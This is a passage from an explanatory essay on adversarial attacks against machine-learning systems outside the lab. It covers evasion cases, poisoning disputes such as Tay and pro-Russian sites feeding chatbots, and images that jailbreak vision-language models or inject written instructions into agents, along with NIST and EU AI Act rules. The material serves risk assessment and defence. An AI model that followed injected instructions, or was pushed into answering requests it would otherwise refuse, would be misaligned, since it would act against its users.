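Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign with a bag or knock it down. They added that designers have to prepare for missing or misleading signs anyway, because wind blows signs over, some junctions lack the sign they should have, and pedestrians wear T-shirts with road signs printed on them. A car that handles these cases safely will also withstand many deliberate attacks, even if a sticker fools its classifier.

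The usual reply is that a subtle attack has advantages over vandalism, and Gilmer and colleagues concede that it may be easier to deny and may work for longer before anyone notices. Human drivers would notice a fallen sign and a crew would repair it, while a sticker that looks like graffiti might stay up for months. But these advantages matter only if the sticker works on the cars that happen to pass, which the results of Wang and colleagues make doubtful for hiding attacks. The reply is stronger for false signs, particularly if people would mistake the printed pattern for an advertisement.

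### Evasion by real attackers

People evade learned systems every day, mostly with cruder methods. The first four cases in the table come from Gilmer and colleagues, and the last comes from Apruzzese and colleagues.

| Case | What happened | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Image spam | Spammers put their message in a picture, made from scratch to escape the filter | Attack |
| Pirated films on YouTube | Uploaders hid films inside 360-degree videos to get past the copyright check | Attack |
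| Polymorphic viruses | Malware authors encrypt the harmful code and randomise the part that decrypts it | Attack, though not every detector it evades uses machine learning |
| Face recognition on the iPhone X | Hackers said that they had broken it | Demonstration |
| Phishing pages that a detector could not place | Some pages used tricks known for decades | Attack; that the tricks caused the uncertainty is partly inference |

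Apruzzese and colleagues looked for attacks closer to those in the laboratory. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and found no incident that involved gradients or what researchers call adversarial examples. They then obtained data from a security company that uses a deep learning system to detect phishing sites. In July 2022 alone, the system could not confidently classify about 9,000 samples and passed them to human experts. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data, and a small subset of the rest used the old tricks.

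This sample consists of pages near the detector's threshold, so it would not include a page that fooled the detector with high confidence, which is what a careful gradient attack aims to do. The incident database similarly omits attacks that nobody notices. Apruzzese and colleagues considered whether real attackers compute gradients and answered, "We cannot prove it (yet)".

Evidence about the money and effort that attacks require supports the same conclusion as the missing incidents. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a hidden detector, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The winners were the last to submit a solution and the third-placed team was the first, so fewer queries did not mean less work. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at the four leading security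 conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted human effort.

Later papers have mostly repeated this view. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) says gradient attacks are impractical against software that detects network intrusions, because outsiders have neither the model's gradients nor a way to query it. It cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the absence of real cases, so it adds little independent evidence. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) examined cases that MITRE, an American research organisation, lists as real-world attacks. It separates out those in which academics attacked a production system without malice, and questions whether anyone else would want to carry out such attacks.

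An attacker who never computes a gradient can still search for a weakness. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) predicts that such an attacker would follow much the same strategy as the paper's own gradient attack, but would try random changes and keep the best instead of using the gradient to choose promising ones. The gradient would then speed up the search for weaknesses that random changes might also reveal. So tests with gradients remain useful to a defender even if no criminal uses them, as long as the defender also tests the cruder changes that criminals do make.

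### Poisoning outside the laboratory

Clear cases of poisoning are harder to find. The most cited example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew within a day, after users got it to post racist and abusive messages. This was an attack, which Microsoft described as coordinated, but the claim that users poisoned Tay's training data is partly an inference. Some of the worst messages came from users asking Tay to repeat a sentence, which requires no learning.

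A more recent dispute concerns the Pravda network, a large group of websites that publish pro-Russian propaganda. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in 2025 that leading chatbots repeated false claims from the network about a third of the time. Other researchers ran their own test that year and found such answers far less often, and mainly on topics that reliable outlets had hardly covered.

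Neither result shows that the propaganda sites changed what a model learned. Many chatbots search the web before they answer, so a false claim may come from a page the chatbot has just retrieved. Testing with search turned off would rule that out, but the model might still have learned the claim from another site. Carlini and colleagues' purchase of expired web domains is better evidence that outsiders can reach training data, though it was a demonstration and nobody received altered pictures.

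The lack of confirmed cases is weaker evidence of safety for poisoning than for evasion, because poisoning is harder to trace. Investigators can later examine a spam message that got through a filter, but a poisoned model contains no record of which documents shaped a given answer, and the developer seldom publishes the training data.

### Images that mislead vision-language models and agents

A vision-language model accepts pictures as well as text and answers in text. It turns a picture into lists of numbers that the language part processes together with the user's words. An attacker who has the weights can compute how each pixel affects the probability of a chosen reply and adjust the pixels in small steps, as in projected gradient descent. This is easier than attacking through text because pixels, unlike words, can be changed slightly. Researchers have made such images for models with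 public weights, including images that lead a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. It is less certain whether images made on one model work on another, closed model.

The attacker often doesn't need gradients here either. A picture can contain a written instruction, which the model may read and follow. This is a form of prompt injection, in which text from an outside source takes the place of the user's instructions. Tekeste and colleagues describe a general shift in recent attacks on large models from small numerical changes to this kind of manipulation.

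The consequences are greater for an agent, since it acts on what it reads. If an agent books travel by looking at screenshots of websites, an attacker only has to place a picture on a page the agent will visit. In *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models* (2026), Radanliev, Santos and Maple separate an agent's perception from its reasoning and its actions, and conclude that no single defence protects all three. An error in perception can affect the agent's reasoning and actions, and an agent that observes the results of its own actions may compound the error.

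Much of this is a conceptual assessment of risk. In their own experiments, Radanliev and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method and Carlini and Wagner's attack on two ordinary image classifiers. They did not test an agent. Their search of one scientific database returned 973 records on adversarial attacks on AI and 101 on attacks on agentic AI, and they describe the second field as still exploratory.

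### What NIST and the EU ask for

NIST AI 100-2, a taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in March 2025, is voluntary guidance. It covers attacks on predictive and generative systems and the limits of existing mitigations. According to the taxonomy, the defences against altered inputs that have held up best are adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification, but they trade accuracy against robustness and require more computation. It describes building a model that is both accurate and resistant to evasion as an open problem.

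Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, to resist attempts by outsiders to change their use, output or performance by exploiting weaknesses. The measures must include, where appropriate, ways to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, and adversarial examples. The article defines adversarial examples as inputs designed to make a model err. This is close to the broad definition that Gilmer and colleagues preferred, and it covers cropping an image or adding a sticker as well as making an invisible change.

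The article sets no perturbation size, poisoned fraction or minimum robust accuracy. A provider could hardly promise complete resistance with current defences, and the words "where appropriate" leave room to argue, much as Apruzzese and colleagues do, that effort should go first to the attacks people actually make. Tekeste and colleagues note that governance rules oblige organisations to check that a model is robust, but don't themselves make it robust.

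These duties do not apply yet. An amending law has moved the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for one group of systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", The National Law Review, July 2026).
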